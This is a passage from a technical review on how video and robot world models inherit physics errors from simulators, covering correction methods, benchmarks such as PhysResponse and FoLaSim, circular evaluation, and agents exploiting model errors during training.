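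They also changed the physics of four simulated tasks, for example by adding wind or reversing the controls. Ordinary fine-tuning on a small set of recordings from the changed task sometimes helped at first, but performance then declined as the models overfitted. ReDRAW kept its performance through 3 million training updates, though it could also overfit when given only a quarter of the recordings. The researchers attribute this stability to the simplicity of the correction, which they note may also restrict the method to simple changes in physics.

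In *Simulation Distillation*, Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) ask whether a world model will "inherit the same biases" as an inexact simulator. They answer that some parts of the model are more sensitive to those biases than others. Their system, SimDist, has an encoder that compresses observations, a dynamics model that predicts how the compressed state changes under an action, and other networks that score the predicted futures. A planner compares many possible action sequences and favours those with the highest scores.

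The scores only need to rank futures correctly. When a robot inserts a peg into a hole, a half-inserted peg should score higher than one lying beside the hole, and this ranking is the same in simulation and reality even if the exact scores are wrong. The dynamics model has to predict what a push will do, so it depends on the simulator's friction and contact forces. Levy and colleagues therefore fine-tune only the dynamics model, on 15 to 30 minutes of real data. The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted compressed state and the one the encoder computes from the next real observation.

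In one test, a four-legged robot with plastic-wrapped feet had to cross a Teflon-covered slope. Before fine-tuning, the world model predicted that the front left foot would hold, but it slipped. After fine-tuning on real data, the model predicted the slip, its average error on a held-out recording fell from 0.076 to 0.019, and the planner chose different movements. This is fairly direct evidence that an error about contact passed from simulation into the world model's predictions about the real robot, and that real data corrected it.

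Another test used overlapping pads of memory foam. The simulator did not model their softness, so no combination of its settings could have reproduced it, but the robot still got further across the foam after fine-tuning. Across the study's four real tasks, SimDist typically scored about twice as high as any alternative.

SimDist's success with fine-tuning seems to conflict with the overfitting that Lanier and colleagues saw. The difference may be because SimDist repeatedly collects new real data with its latest planner, so the robot acts on the model's mistakes and records the results, while ReDRAW learns from one fixed set of recordings. SimDist's simulated training also includes many deliberate errors and recoveries. In a simulated test of peg insertion, success fell from 90% to 10% when the training data contained only expert movements.

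The encoder needs to stay frozen during fine-tuning. When Levy and colleagues fine-tuned it as well, performance collapsed because the scoring networks received inputs unlike those they had trained on. However, a frozen encoder may discard a real effect that never mattered in simulation, and the dynamics model cannot learn to predict an effect missing from its inputs and targets. The frozen scores can also stop distinguishing good attempts from very good ones, which limits further improvement.

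Neither method helps much with an event that nobody can record. Seventeen minutes of recorded lane following can correct a model's steering but contain no information about a crash. Both methods also use fairly small models that predict compressed states for one robot, while the video generators discussed earlier produce full images of almost any scene. Lanier and colleagues propose testing learned corrections on large, general world models as future work.

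## Tests that read the physics back from a model's predictions

When a physics engine gets a motion wrong, a developer can usually find the parameter, missing mechanism or solver setting responsible. A learned model's error is spread across its weights, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out, so there is no friction setting to look up. Testers have to infer the physics from the model's predictions instead. Two benchmarks from November 2026 do this. *PhysResponse* estimates the gravity, friction and speed in generated videos, while *FoLaSim* (Gu and Yan, 2026) checks whether a predicted motion fits the forces acting on the objects.

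### Replaying a scene until it matches

The PhysResponse tests start from simulated scenes of household objects, such as a book sliding into a can. A video model receives the first frame and a caption that gives the gravity, friction and starting speed. The team then runs the same scene in a simulator with many values of one setting and looks for the run whose motion best matches the generated video.

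Software tracks each object and draws a box around it in every frame. It compares the four edges of that box with the edges in each replay and adds up the differences. The estimate is the setting θ with the smallest total mismatch L:

θ̂ = arg min L(θ, Δ), over all candidate θ and Δ

Here Δ is a small shift in the starting time, the same for every object. It prevents a late start from counting as weak gravity. The fall-time measure described earlier could not distinguish the two.

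Suppose the mismatch is 9 for a gravity of 5 m/s², 2 for 10 m/s² and 6 for 20 m/s². A parabola through these points, with gravity on a logarithmic scale, has its minimum at about 11 m/s². The team leaves the requested value out of the candidates to avoid biasing the search towards it. If the mismatch stays low up to one end of the range, the video gives only an upper or lower limit. If it is low across the whole range, the setting cannot be estimated from the video.

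To check the method, the team applied it to the simulator's own videos, for which they knew the true values. The errors were 3.6% for gravity, 1.4% for friction and 1.1% for speed. The method could therefore miss a gravity error of 2% or 3%, which is about what a coarse time step produces.

### When two causes produce the same motion

Some settings cannot be recovered from a video however well the software tracks it. A block sliding across a level table has the acceleration

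a = −μg

so its motion depends only on the product of friction μ and gravity g. A block that starts at 2 metres per second and slows by 2.94 m/s² every second stops after 68 centimetres. That could be a friction of 0.3 under Earth's gravity, 0.6 under half of Earth's gravity, or 1.8 on the Moon. All three videos would be identical.

PhysResponse avoids this problem by fixing one factor at the requested value and estimating the other. The estimate will be wrong if the model departs from the requested value. For example, if a model's gravity is 20% too weak and a tester assumes 9.81 m/s², the estimated friction will be 20% too low, even if the model handles friction correctly. A tester looking for an engine's friction error could easily mistake a gravity error for one.

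A different scene can separate gravity g from the friction coefficient μ. A block slides down a ramp at angle θ with acceleration g·(sin θ − μ·cos θ), so two ramps at different angles give two equations for the two unknowns. A block that slides off the edge of the table also works, because friction doesn't act on it during the fall.

### What ten video models did with the requested physics

The team tested ten models on 100 scenes with four styles of caption, which gave 4,000 videos. For each type of scene, it kept the 10% of videos that constrained the setting most tightly and took their median error. Any video in this group that could not be measured counted as a 100% error. The last column of the table comes from a separate test, explained below.

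| Model | Gravity error | Friction error | Speed error | Distance moved (1 = correct) | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 114.5% | 166.0% | 93.0% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 89.2% | 76.8% | 81.9% | 0.06 | 7.7% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 81.8% | 77.0% | 53.5% | 0.66 | 12.3% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 86.5% | 77.0% | 63.9% | 0.10 | 13.7% |
| MiniMax-H3 | 73.5% | 68.7% | 76.8% | 0.80 | 23.1% |
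| PhysAlign | 93.5% | 74.4% | 63.1% | 0.29 | 20.2% |
| PhysRVG | 140.3% | 77.7% | 93.4% | 0.01 | 0% |
| VideoGPA | 86.5% | 101.1% | 91.1% | 0.11 | 7.2% |
| Wan2.2 14B | 88.9% | 74.9% | 78.4% | 0.63 | 30.7% |
| Wan2.2 5B | 94.9% | 130.3% | 85.8% | 0.06 | 0% |
| Simulator's own videos | 3.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.91 | – |

The gravity recovered from the models' videos had little relation to the gravity requested. Within each type of scene, the team ranked the videos by requested gravity and by recovered gravity, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The ten models scored between −0.13 and +0.16, while the simulator's own videos scored +0.77. When a caption specified the Moon's gravity of 1.62 m/s², the value that best matched MiniMax-H3's output was 11.8 m/s².

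Khanbayov and Kurban had already traced such wrong values to the random seed. They saw the same pattern in two model families and two physical systems, and again with a second tracking program. PhysResponse used a single seed throughout, so its averages may partly reflect the choice of seed.

The error percentages are harder to interpret than the correlations. A model with almost no gravity has an error of just under 100%, whereas the error for the Moon video is 628%. Gravity that is too strong can therefore produce a much larger error than gravity that is too weak. PhysRVG has the largest gravity error although its objects hardly move, perhaps because an object that stops almost at once on a level surface looks as if it is under very strong gravity.

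Ordinary image similarity measures would not have shown most of this. A clip that simply repeated the first frame scored better than every model on two standard similarity measures and on the position of the objects.

### Pairs in which a small change flips the outcome

An error in gravity or speed matters most when it changes the outcome. PhysResponse therefore searched the simulator for pairs of similar settings that lead to opposite outcomes. In one pair, a slower book leaves a can on the table, while a faster one tips it onto a shelf. A model gets credit for a pair only if both videos show the right outcome.

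This prevents a model from scoring well by always producing the same ending. A model that always leaves the can on the table gets half of the single videos right but none of the pairs. PhysRVG comes close to this, with about 50% of single outcomes correct and no pairs. Tossing a coin for each video would get 25% of the pairs right. Only Wan2.2 14B beat that, with 30.7% under one style of caption and 42.1% under another, and some of those captions stated the outcome. When the captions left out the outcome, no model got more than 12% of the pairs right.

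Predictions often had the right outcome but the wrong gravity. Of 2,385 gravity measurements that the team could compare with an outcome, 929 had a large gravity error but the right outcome, and 48 had a small gravity error but the wrong outcome. The first combination is not surprising, since a can falls off a shelf under almost any gravity. A count of correct outcomes could therefore miss an inherited gravity error that would show up clearly in the timing. Software also judged the outcomes, and it agreed with human annotators in only 79% of the cases it decided.

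### Fine-tuning and a yardstick from the same engines

The team also built a training set of 72,000 clips, covering 20 types of interaction under gravities from 1.62 to 24 m/s². It fine-tuned Wan2.2 5B on 16 of these types and gave the model an extra input for the numbers in the captions. On the four types left out of training, the gravity error fell from 140.3% to between 39.8% and 68.6%, depending on the caption style used in training. The speed error fell from 93.1% to between 13.0% and 16.4%.

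These improvements are large, but the test of unfamiliar interactions contains only 20 scenes, with no new objects and no new ranges of gravity or friction. Part of the overall gain may also come from videos that became measurable. Human annotators judged 35% of the original model's videos measurable, compared with about 80% after fine-tuning. Better values did not always bring better outcomes. Under the more detailed captions, one of the two fine-tuned versions got 4.8% of pairs right, compared with 8.3% for the original model.

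The training clips come from two physics engines, with 2,640 clips of each interaction type from Genesis and 960 from Isaac Sim. The replays that serve as the yardstick come from the same engines. **A model that had inherited the engines' errors would therefore score well on this test, and a model with correct physics would lose points.**

In the earlier example, the engine makes a ball fall 1/30 too far in half a second. If a model copies this error, its falls match the replay at 9.81 m/s² exactly, and the test reports no error. If a model instead predicts the real fall correctly, the best match is the replay at 9.49 m/s², and the test reports an error of 3%.

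Collisions could produce a larger distortion. Suppose a real can hit by a book moves off at 80% of the book's speed, but the engine's can moves off at 60%. If the book arrives at 1.5 metres per second, the can moves off at 1.2 metres per second in a correct video. The engine needs a book speed of 2.0 metres per second to produce the same result, so matching only the can's motion would give a speed error of 33% for a correct video.

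This problem hardly affects the ranking of today's models, whose errors are many times larger, but it will matter more as models approach the accuracy of the engines. The check on the simulator's own videos cannot reveal it, because both sides of the comparison contain the same error. Developers can introduce the same circularity into training. *Physical AI* describes a method that recovers a robot's actions from generated videos, replays them in a simulator and keeps the videos whose motion matches the simulation. Such a filter would favour videos that share the simulator's mistakes.

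Testing on real recordings avoids this circularity. The fine-tuned models had lower gravity and ramp-friction errors on real videos from WorldBench, another physics benchmark, so some of what they learned carried over. But Wan2.2 5B's gravity was so inaccurate before fine-tuning that it could have improved even if the model also learned the engines' smaller errors.

### Same appearance, different law

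A tester who changes the gravity described in a caption cannot be sure that the model has understood the caption. Gu and Yan instead change the physical system and show the model a recording of how it moves. They distinguish a mechanism's form (how its parts look and fit together) from its law (the masses, friction and other properties that determine how it responds to a force).

The simulator, which runs on the MuJoCo engine, produces two kinds of robot pairs. In the first kind, the robots look different but obey the same law. For example, the simulator can replace every part of a robot with a plain box that has the same mass, centre of mass and resistance to rotation. On nineteen robots, the originals and the box versions moved identically to within the computer's rounding error. In the second kind, the robots look the same but obey different laws, because every part of one is denser. In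 one run with the same controller, a four-legged robot walked 1.71 metres, while a copy made of material 1.4 times as dense walked only 0.96 metres.

Density leads to another case of two causes that produce one motion. For a single joint, the law has the form

I·α + m·g·l·sin θ + d = u

where I is the moment of inertia, α is the angular acceleration, the second term is the pull of gravity, d is friction and u is the motor's torque. Multiply I, m and d by 1.4 and the left side becomes 1.4 times as large. If the motor is off, u is zero and the joint swings exactly as before. If the motor applies a fixed torque, the heavier joint responds less. A video of a freely swinging arm therefore contains no information about its density, and a tester has to know the applied torque to find it.

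### Effort that the motion leaves unexplained

Knowing the torque also allows a check on a single prediction. The software measures the predicted motion, calculates the torque needed to produce it, and subtracts the torque the motor applied. Gu and Yan call the difference "unexplained effort". Suppose an arm with a moment of inertia of 0.5 kg·m² turns in a horizontal plane without friction. If a predicted video shows it accelerating at 4 rad/s², the motion requires a torque of 2 newton-metres. If the motor applied only 1.4 newton-metres, the remaining 0.6 are unexplained.

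This check requires only the true law and the applied torque, not a recording of what really happened next. The software compares the result with a measurement floor, the amount that tracking errors alone would produce.

Unexplained torque can expose errors that look harmless on screen. In one test, the researchers slowed a correct motion to 80% of its speed. Every joint stayed intact, but 5.9 newton-metres of torque were unexplained at one motor and 2.9 at the other. In another test, a controller kept pulling the mechanism back to its planned path, so a predictor with the wrong physical law stayed within 0.01 radians of the correct motion but still left 0.26 newton-metres unexplained.

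The method is poor at detecting unrealistic bounces. When objects touch, the software is not given the contact force, so it accepts any push that the laws of friction allow. It can detect an apple floating 2 centimetres above its support, because nothing is there to push it up. But a ball that bounces too high would probably pass, since a harder push from the floor would explain the motion. This is a serious limitation for a study of simulator errors, because bounces are among the things that engines simulate least accurately.

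### Reuse, adjustment, consistency and anchor

One prediction can fit the law by luck, so Gu and Yan combine four tests:

- Reuse: if two mechanisms look different but obey the same law, the model should predict corresponding motions for them.
- Adjustment: if the law changes and the appearance doesn't, the prediction should change by the right amount.
- Consistency: one law should explain the model's predictions for different pushes and starting positions.
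- Anchor: on at least one mechanism with known forces, the predictions should agree with the true law.

A model that never moves anything passes the reuse test, because its predictions for the two mechanisms agree. A model that treats every object as having 1.4 times its true mass passes the reuse and consistency tests and predicts free motion perfectly. Gu and Yan prove that a model passes all four tests if and only if its predictions are correct for every mechanism tested. The proof assumes that a chain of matched pairs connects each mechanism to the anchor, and that the true laws are among the candidates considered.

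Like the model with the heavy objects, a model that had perfectly copied an engine's wrong law would pass the tests of agreement between predictions, just as a model with consistent but wrong gravity passes the two-ball test. Only an anchor taken from real measurements could expose the error, and in most of these experiments the anchor came from MuJoCo. That matters little for free motion, where MuJoCo follows textbook mechanics closely, but the test is circular again wherever contact is involved.

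### Models that did not adjust

Gu and Yan tested four video models without any additional training: LingBot-VA, BWM, Ctrl-World and Cosmos3-Nano. They changed a mechanism's density and compared the predicted change in motion, Δŝ, with the true change, Δs:

gain = ⟨Δŝ, Δs⟩ / ‖Δs‖²

The gain is 1 if the prediction changes exactly as it should and 0 if it doesn't respond. All four models failed this test, though their videos looked very different. LingBot-VA and BWM hardly moved the mechanisms, and BWM added robot arms that were not in the scene. Ctrl-World drew an arm across the mechanism. Cosmos3-Nano moved the parts too far and usually broke the joints.

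The mechanisms were flat arrangements of rods and joints, unlike the robots and everyday scenes in these models' training data, so the failures do not show that the models would ignore a heavier object in a kitchen. The results from the three models that accept a recording as evidence are more informative. A recording of a mechanism that looked right but followed the wrong physical law helped all three more than a recording of one that looked different but followed the right law. Appearance affected their predictions more than physics did, as in Kang and colleagues' model, which kept a ball's colour and changed its speed.

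Training data can affect whether a model benefits more from evidence with the right law or evidence with the right appearance. Gu and Yan trained a small image-based model on several collections of simulated clips. When the density of each mechanism never varied, evidence with the right law helped more in only two of five training runs. When the collection showed each mechanism at three densities, it helped more in all five.

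They found a similar effect in a compact model that predicts the joint angles of a robot arm and produces no video. After training on arms with varied masses and motors, its average error was 0.06 degrees when it received a recording of the same arm, 0.27 degrees without a recording, and 0.48 degrees with a recording of a different arm. The model relied on the recording enough that the wrong one made its predictions worse than having none. The same network trained on a single arm did not use the recording, even when it contradicted what the network had learned.

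The single-arm result suggests that training on a simulator with one fixed setting risks inherited error. If friction is the same in every clip, inferring it from earlier frames does not improve a network's predictions. The network may then fail to adjust when later frames show a different friction.

### A payload that hardly shows

The last FoLaSim experiment used a real arm with position-controlled motors. The researchers attached either a 6-gram block or a 47-gram wrench and gave the arm the same commands as when it was empty. They used the block to measure ordinary variation, because it is too light to have much effect.

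| Change from the empty arm | Block (6 g) | Wrench (47 g) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | 0.11° | 0.33° |
| Load on the shoulder motor (share of rated torque) | at most 0.25% | 1.95% |
| Load on the wrist motor (share of rated torque) | at most 0.25% | 0.82% |

The wrench changed the motion about three times as much as the block did, but it changed the shoulder load ten times as much and the wrist load forty times as much. The difference comes from the controller, which makes the motors push harder when extra weight pulls the arm off course, until the arm is almost back on its path. Gu and Yan show that the information about the law in the motion shrinks with the square of the controller's strength, so doubling the strength leaves about a quarter of it. Information about the law remains in the motor effort.

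A third of a degree is practically invisible in a video. A world model could therefore learn the wrong mass for a tool from simulated clips and still generate videos of a robot carrying it that look right. The mistake would show only when the controller reached its limits or the robot let go of the tool. To detect such an error, testers have to either record the motor loads along with the video or film a movement that no controller corrects, such as a throw.

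### A procedure for detecting inherited error

Neither benchmark was designed to show where a wrong value comes from. Combined with the other experiments, though, they supply the parts of a test that could:

1. Measure the direction and size of the engine's error against recordings of real events, such as those that Wang and colleagues made for *GAUGE*. The same software should track the real, simulated and generated videos, so that its own errors cancel.
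2. Train models that differ only in the clips. One version gets clips from the engine and another gets none, or each gets clips from a different engine. The scenes, captions, rendering and number of clips should be the same. Because rendering can run separately from physics, one renderer can draw the motion from both engines.
3. Test on real measurements. The models start from photographs of the recorded events, with many seeds, and the recordings provide the correct answer.
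4. Compare the errors. If the model inherited the engine's error, its predictions should move in the engine's direction, and by an amount that depends on the size of the engine's error.

Using two engines solves a problem that a single comparison leaves open. Thozhiyoor and colleagues' clips raised Wan 5B's effective gravity from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s². If those clips had contained slightly too much gravity, the model's gravity would still have been far too low. Its error would have had the opposite sign from the engine's, although the clips had shaped it. With two engines, A and B, researchers can instead calculate

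h = (m_A − m_B) / (s_A − s_B)

where s_A and s_B are the values measured in the two sets of clips, and m_A and m_B are the values measured in videos from the two models. Errors that both models had from the start cancel. If h is 0, the difference between the engines did not reach the models, and if h is 1, it passed on completely.

Pendulums would be a good place to start. In *GAUGE*, a pendulum's swing took 1.10 times as long in Isaac Sim as in reality, and 2.47 times as long in Genesis. If a model trained on Isaac Sim clips produced swings 1.3 times as long as real ones, and a model trained on Genesis clips produced swings 1.9 times as long, then h, the difference between the models' ratios divided by the difference between the simulators' ratios, would be 0.6/1.37, or 0.44.

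Small engine errors are much harder to detect. In the example with 60 steps per second, the apparent gravity is 0.33 m/s² too high. Wan 5B's gravity moved about 58% of the way from its original value to that of the clips, so the expected shift from this error is 0.19 m/s². The model's results vary so widely from video to video that detecting this shift at two standard errors would take roughly 2,700 independent videos per model, whereas Thozhiyoor and colleagues used 300. Comparing models on the same scenes and seeds, or deliberately enlarging the engine's error, would reduce the number needed. An enlarged error can show that inheritance is possible, but measuring the size of the effect in practice requires clips made with ordinary settings.

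The software that reads the videos also needs checking. *PhySimCode* (Kundu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that multimodal language models are unreliable at estimating the gravity or friction in a clip. Ten models were given simulated videos and asked for the physical laws, the parameter values and a program to reproduce the scene. The models stated laws well, scoring between 4.27 and 4.93 out of 5, but scored at most 2.47 for identifying the laws at work in the video. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, estimated 7.7% of the parameters to within 20% of their true values. Newer models may do better, but tracking and fitting have an advantage because researchers can calculate the error of those methods.

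### Matched errors in weather and fluid models

Outside video, researchers have matched a learned model's error to its training data quite closely. Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, examined two AI weather models, NVIDIA's FourCastNet and Huawei's Pangu. Both were trained on reconstructions of past weather centred on the late 1990s. Their forecasts of winter land temperatures for 2020 to 2025 were too cold by 0.07 to 0.45 degrees Celsius on average and resembled the climate of 15 to 20 years earlier.

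The error is in the direction expected from training on older data, and it is largest where that data is sparsest. FourCastNet's hottest forecasts were 0.91 degrees too cold, while its coldest ones had almost no bias. The training data contained two to three times as many examples of comparable cold as of comparable heat. A third model, ACE2, was most biased in the regions and seasons that had warmed most between 1940–1979 and 1980–2022. This is a sampling error, since the old temperatures were correct when they occurred. Landsberg and Barnes did not retrain the models on newer data, so their evidence is that the errors match the direction, size and pattern expected from older data.

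Mohan, Chattopadhyay and Miller (2024), in *What You See is Not What You Get*, provide the closest example of an error inherited from a simulator. They studied networks that supply a missing term in an equation for fluid flow:

∂φ/∂t = φ·∂φ/∂x + ν·∂²φ/∂x²

Here φ is the speed of the fluid, and the last term describes how viscosity smooths it out. A computer approximates the slopes using differences between neighbouring grid points, which leaves a small error. Mohan and colleagues trained a network to replace the viscosity term and found that it learned this error along with the physics. Their models predicted new conditions accurately mainly when the software around the network used the same approximation as the training data, so that the errors matched. Accuracy that depends on this match would disappear if the solver changed.

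The opposite can also happen. Koehler and Thuerey (2025), in *Neural Emulator Superiority*, trained networks only on data from a crude solver, then compared both with a more accurate one:

ξ = (error of the network) / (error of the crude solver)

A value below 1 means that the network is more accurate than its training data. For a simple equation for how a substance drifts in a current, almost every type of network scored below 1 after several prediction steps. In another test, the crude solver stopped each calculation too early, which made shock waves travel in the wrong direction through space and time. A network predicted the shocks' path better than the solver did, even though the network had trained only on smooth frames from before the shocks formed.

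Koehler and Thuerey attribute this to the structure of the networks, which favours simpler rules than the ones that produced the solver's errors. They stress that it happens only under certain conditions and requires the crude solver to be fairly inaccurate. A large video model can easily represent a ball that bounces too high, so its structure may offer less protection. Their result is still a reason to measure whether a model inherits its simulator's errors instead of assuming that it does. It also illustrates the circularity problem, since the better network would have received the worse score if the crude solver had been the reference.

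The ratio ξ alone cannot identify an inherited error, because it ignores the direction of the errors. If an engine's ball bounces 10 centimetres too high and a model's ball bounces 10 centimetres too low, ξ is 1, although the model has not copied the engine's error.

### Tracing a motion back to training clips

*Motion Attribution for Video Generation* (2026) presents Motive, a method that estimates which training clips influenced a generated motion. It takes less compute than retraining a large video model for every suspected error. Methods of this kind use gradients, which show how a clip would change the model's weights during training. A training clip scores high if it would change the weights in much the same way as the generated video would.

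Earlier versions of this approach worked on still images, and with video they mostly found clips that looked similar. Motive gives more weight to the parts of the calculation that concern movement, and corrects for distortions in the scores caused by clip length. Fine-tuning on clips selected using these scores improved the motion in the model's videos.

A tester could apply the method to a ball that bounces too high and check whether the most influential clips came from a simulator. Even if they did, those clips might have influenced how the ball moves without causing the extra height. To test this, the tester could remove the highest-scoring simulated clips, retrain the model, and measure the bounce again. The tester could then compare the result with that of a model retrained after removing the same number of random clips.

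Three searches of recent preprints found no study that traced a physics error in generated video to simulator clips, and none that ran the full detection procedure on a video model. The *PhysResponse* collection already provides some of the material for such a test, with 52,800 clips from Genesis and 19,200 from Isaac Sim. Researchers could fine-tune one model on each engine's clips, after checking that the two sets cover the same scenes in equal numbers, and score both models against replays from both engines. If each model scored better against the engine that produced its training clips, that would be evidence that the models had inherited their engines' physics. Comparing their predictions with real recordings of the same events would show how far each model had moved from reality.

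## What agents do when the simulated physics is wrong

A wrong prediction harms an agent only if it changes what the agent does. This can happen in three of the uses that Mei and colleagues describe: planning with a world model, training inside it, and comparing finished policies in it.

When an agent plans, a physics error leads it to choose a bad action. Suppose a robot has to push a block so that it stops half a metre away. Its world model was trained on clips with a friction coefficient of 0.2, but the real table's coefficient is 0.3. The planner chooses a starting speed of 1.4 metres per second, and the real block stops after 33 centimetres.

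In training, the agent can learn to rely on the error. If objects in the model never slip, a loose grip earns the same reward as a firm one, and the agent may settle on the loose grip. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, calls this "model exploitation".

When developers use a world model to evaluate policies, the error can make a worse policy rank above a better one. Suppose policy A sets objects down gently and succeeds 70% of the time, while policy B drops them and succeeds 50% of the time because some bounce away. If the world model was trained on clips in which nothing bounces, it may predict an 80% success rate for B, and the developers will deploy the worse policy.

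### Why choosing enlarges small errors

A model can be accurate on average and still mislead a planner badly. Suppose a planner compares 100 ways of moving a cup onto a shelf. Ninety-nine are careful movements that succeed 80% of the time, and the model rates them correctly. The last is a throw that succeeds 20% of the time, but the model rates it at 90%. The average error over all 100 actions is only 0.7 percentage points. But the planner always chooses the throw, so the robot's success rate falls from 80% to 20%.

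An error that raises or lowers every action's score equally doesn't change which action the agent chooses. If the model scored all 100 actions ten points too high, their order would stay the same. Physics errors are dangerous when they favour some actions over others, as when a wrong bounce inflates the scores for throwing but not for placing.

Even when a model's errors are random, a planner that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to overrate it, and the overestimate grows with the number of actions compared. Suppose all actions are equally good and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best-looking of 10 actions is then overrated by about 8 points on average, the best of 100 by 13, and the best of 1,000 by 16.

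Usually some actions really are better than others. If their true success rates also follow a bell curve, the chosen action's apparent advantage over the average action is partly real and partly imaginary. The imaginary share is

σ_e² / (σ_e² + σ_t²)

where σ_e is the standard deviation of the model's errors and σ_t that of the true success rates. If both are 5 points, half of the apparent advantage is imaginary. If the true rates vary by only 2 points, the share is 86%. A model that is accurate enough to tell good actions from terrible ones may therefore be useless for choosing among good ones.

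Training inside a model repeats this selection many times. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that the generated experience depends on the current policy, so errors compound along the paths the policy takes. Once a policy benefits from an error, it will visit the same situation more often.

### An agent that put out fireballs

The best-known case of exploitation comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). They trained an agent to dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room in VizDoom, a research version of the game Doom. They first recorded 10,000 rounds of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next set of numbers and whether the agent would die. The agent then trained entirely inside these predictions. Its score was the number of time steps it survived,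 up to 2,100.

In early experiments, the agent found ways to move that stopped the predicted monsters from firing. When a fireball began to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving in a certain way. Neither works in the real game. The model had learned from random play, so its predictions were unreliable for the unusual movements the agent discovered. The agent also received the model's internal memory as input, which made such weaknesses easier to find.

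Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the model more random. Their network assigns probabilities to several possible next states, and a setting called the temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. They trained an agent at each of five temperatures and tested each one in the real game.

| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
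| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random actions | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agent scored almost perfectly in the model and slightly worse than random in the real game. At 0.10, this happened because the predicted monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so it had nothing to learn. At 1.15, the agent did better in the real game than in the model. At 1.30, its score in the real game was lower than at 1.15 but varied less from round to round.

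Randomness disrupts tricks that depend on the model responding the same way each time, but it should help less against a consistent physics error. If fireballs in the model always flew 10% too slowly, the agent would still tend to dodge too late, although it might learn to keep a wider margin because of the randomness.

The errors in this experiment arose in the model itself, since it had learned from the same game in which Ha and Schmidhuber later tested the agent. An agent could exploit an error inherited from a simulator in the same way, because its reward depends only on what the model predicts.

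### Correcting the world model before training

Newer methods try to limit exploitation. *HaWMPO* (2026) reduces the policy's reward for badly hallucinated stretches of generated video. *WoVR* (2026) starts its generated videos from key moments in a task, which leaves errors less time to build up, and updates the world model along with the policy. In tests on real robots, it raised one policy's average success rate by 22.3 percentage points. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) pretrains its world model on data from the simulator ManiSkill and later retrains it on the policy's own attempts. Retraining on attempts by a real robot could correct inherited errors, but retraining on simulated attempts would reinforce them.

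Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GroundedDream*, correct the world model first and then freeze it while the policy trains. They start from Cosmos 3 Edge and compare its predictions with recordings of what really followed the same actions:

1. The world model receives the first frame of a recording and the recorded actions. It predicts the video in four pieces, 3.2 seconds in total for the simulated tasks, and each piece starts from the last frame the model generated.
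2. A frozen video network, V-JEPA 2, converts the prediction and the recording into features that describe how the scene changes.
3. Another network, the critic, learns to give recordings higher scores than predictions. It also receives the first frame, the instruction and the actions, so it can learn whether the outcome fits the actions.
4. The world model trains to raise the critic's score for its predictions.

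With z for the features of a recording, ẑ for those of a prediction, c for the shared starting conditions and D for the critic's score, the critic learns to enlarge the gap

E[D(z, c)] − E[D(ẑ, c)]

and the world model learns to close it. A limit on how steeply D can change makes this gap an estimate of the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The world model also keeps its ordinary flow-matching loss, so that the picture stays sharp.

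The critic scores all four pieces together because evidence about an action often comes late. When a gripper closes, its fingers may hide the object, and only the next second of video shows whether the object rises with them.

For LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, the recordings come from the simulator, so the alignment pulls the world model towards the simulator's physics. Liu and colleagues test most of the resulting policies in the same simulator, where an inherited error would not lower the score. The real-robot experiments use recordings of 80 real attempts per task by the initial policy, including failures.

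The real tasks were setting a bottle upright, grasping a pen, stacking cups and inserting a test tube. The initial policy had learned from ten human demonstrations per task. The team trained it further by reinforcement learning, once inside the original world model and once inside the aligned one, and tested each version in 50 trials per task.

| Policy | Successes in 200 real trials |
|---|---|
| Initial policy | 62 (31%) |
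| Trained in the original world model | 78 (39%) |
| Trained in the aligned world model | 102 (51%) |

The difference between the last two rows would arise by chance less than 2% of the time (p = 0.016). Both world models used the same real recordings, so the extra gain comes from the alignment, not from more data. The alignment also improved how the videos look, so better physics may not explain the whole gain.

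The team also tested whether the policy was exploiting the world model during training. They replayed actions from the generated videos in the simulator and checked whether the actions earned or missed a reward in both. They measured agreement with an F1 score averaged over successes and failures. On one bowl-placement task, it rose from 70% to 86% over 50 rounds of training in the aligned model, and from 63% to 80% in the original model. Agreement should have fallen if the policy had increasingly relied on errors. However, 50 rounds on one task is a short test, and longer training gives a policy more chances to find a weakness.

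Training in the original world model also improved the policy, so a flawed model can still be useful. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* that one reason is the visual variety generated video adds, which can help a policy even when the video shows the wrong response to an action. So an improved policy is not evidence that the world model's physics is right.

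Chen and colleagues gave six world models trained on expert demonstrations both expert actions and other feasible ones, and compared the predictions with a simulator's replay of the same actions. With the other actions, every model predicted the position of the robot's hand less accurately, and the videos became incoherent more often. A policy in training tries many such actions. The team's own method teaches a world model how the outcome changes when the action changes, which is close to training a causal belief. But most of the examples come from a simulator, so the model learns the simulator's responses.

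### When evaluation favours the wrong policy

A world model used for evaluation mainly has to rank policies correctly and doesn't need to predict every success rate exactly. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) measures this as the correlation between success rates in the model and in reality. That correlation can be high even when the model misranks the best policies, which are the ones the developer has to choose between.

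*PrimeSim* (2026) tested eight policies in the LIBERO simulator and in a Wan model fine-tuned on the same tasks. The two sets of success rates had a 0.91 correlation, but the Wan model underrated the three best policies. These succeeded in 79%, 82% and 85% of simulator trials. The Wan model's estimates were 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points lower, or about 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7%, which puts the best policy last among the three. PrimeSim's own world model ranked all eight correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points.

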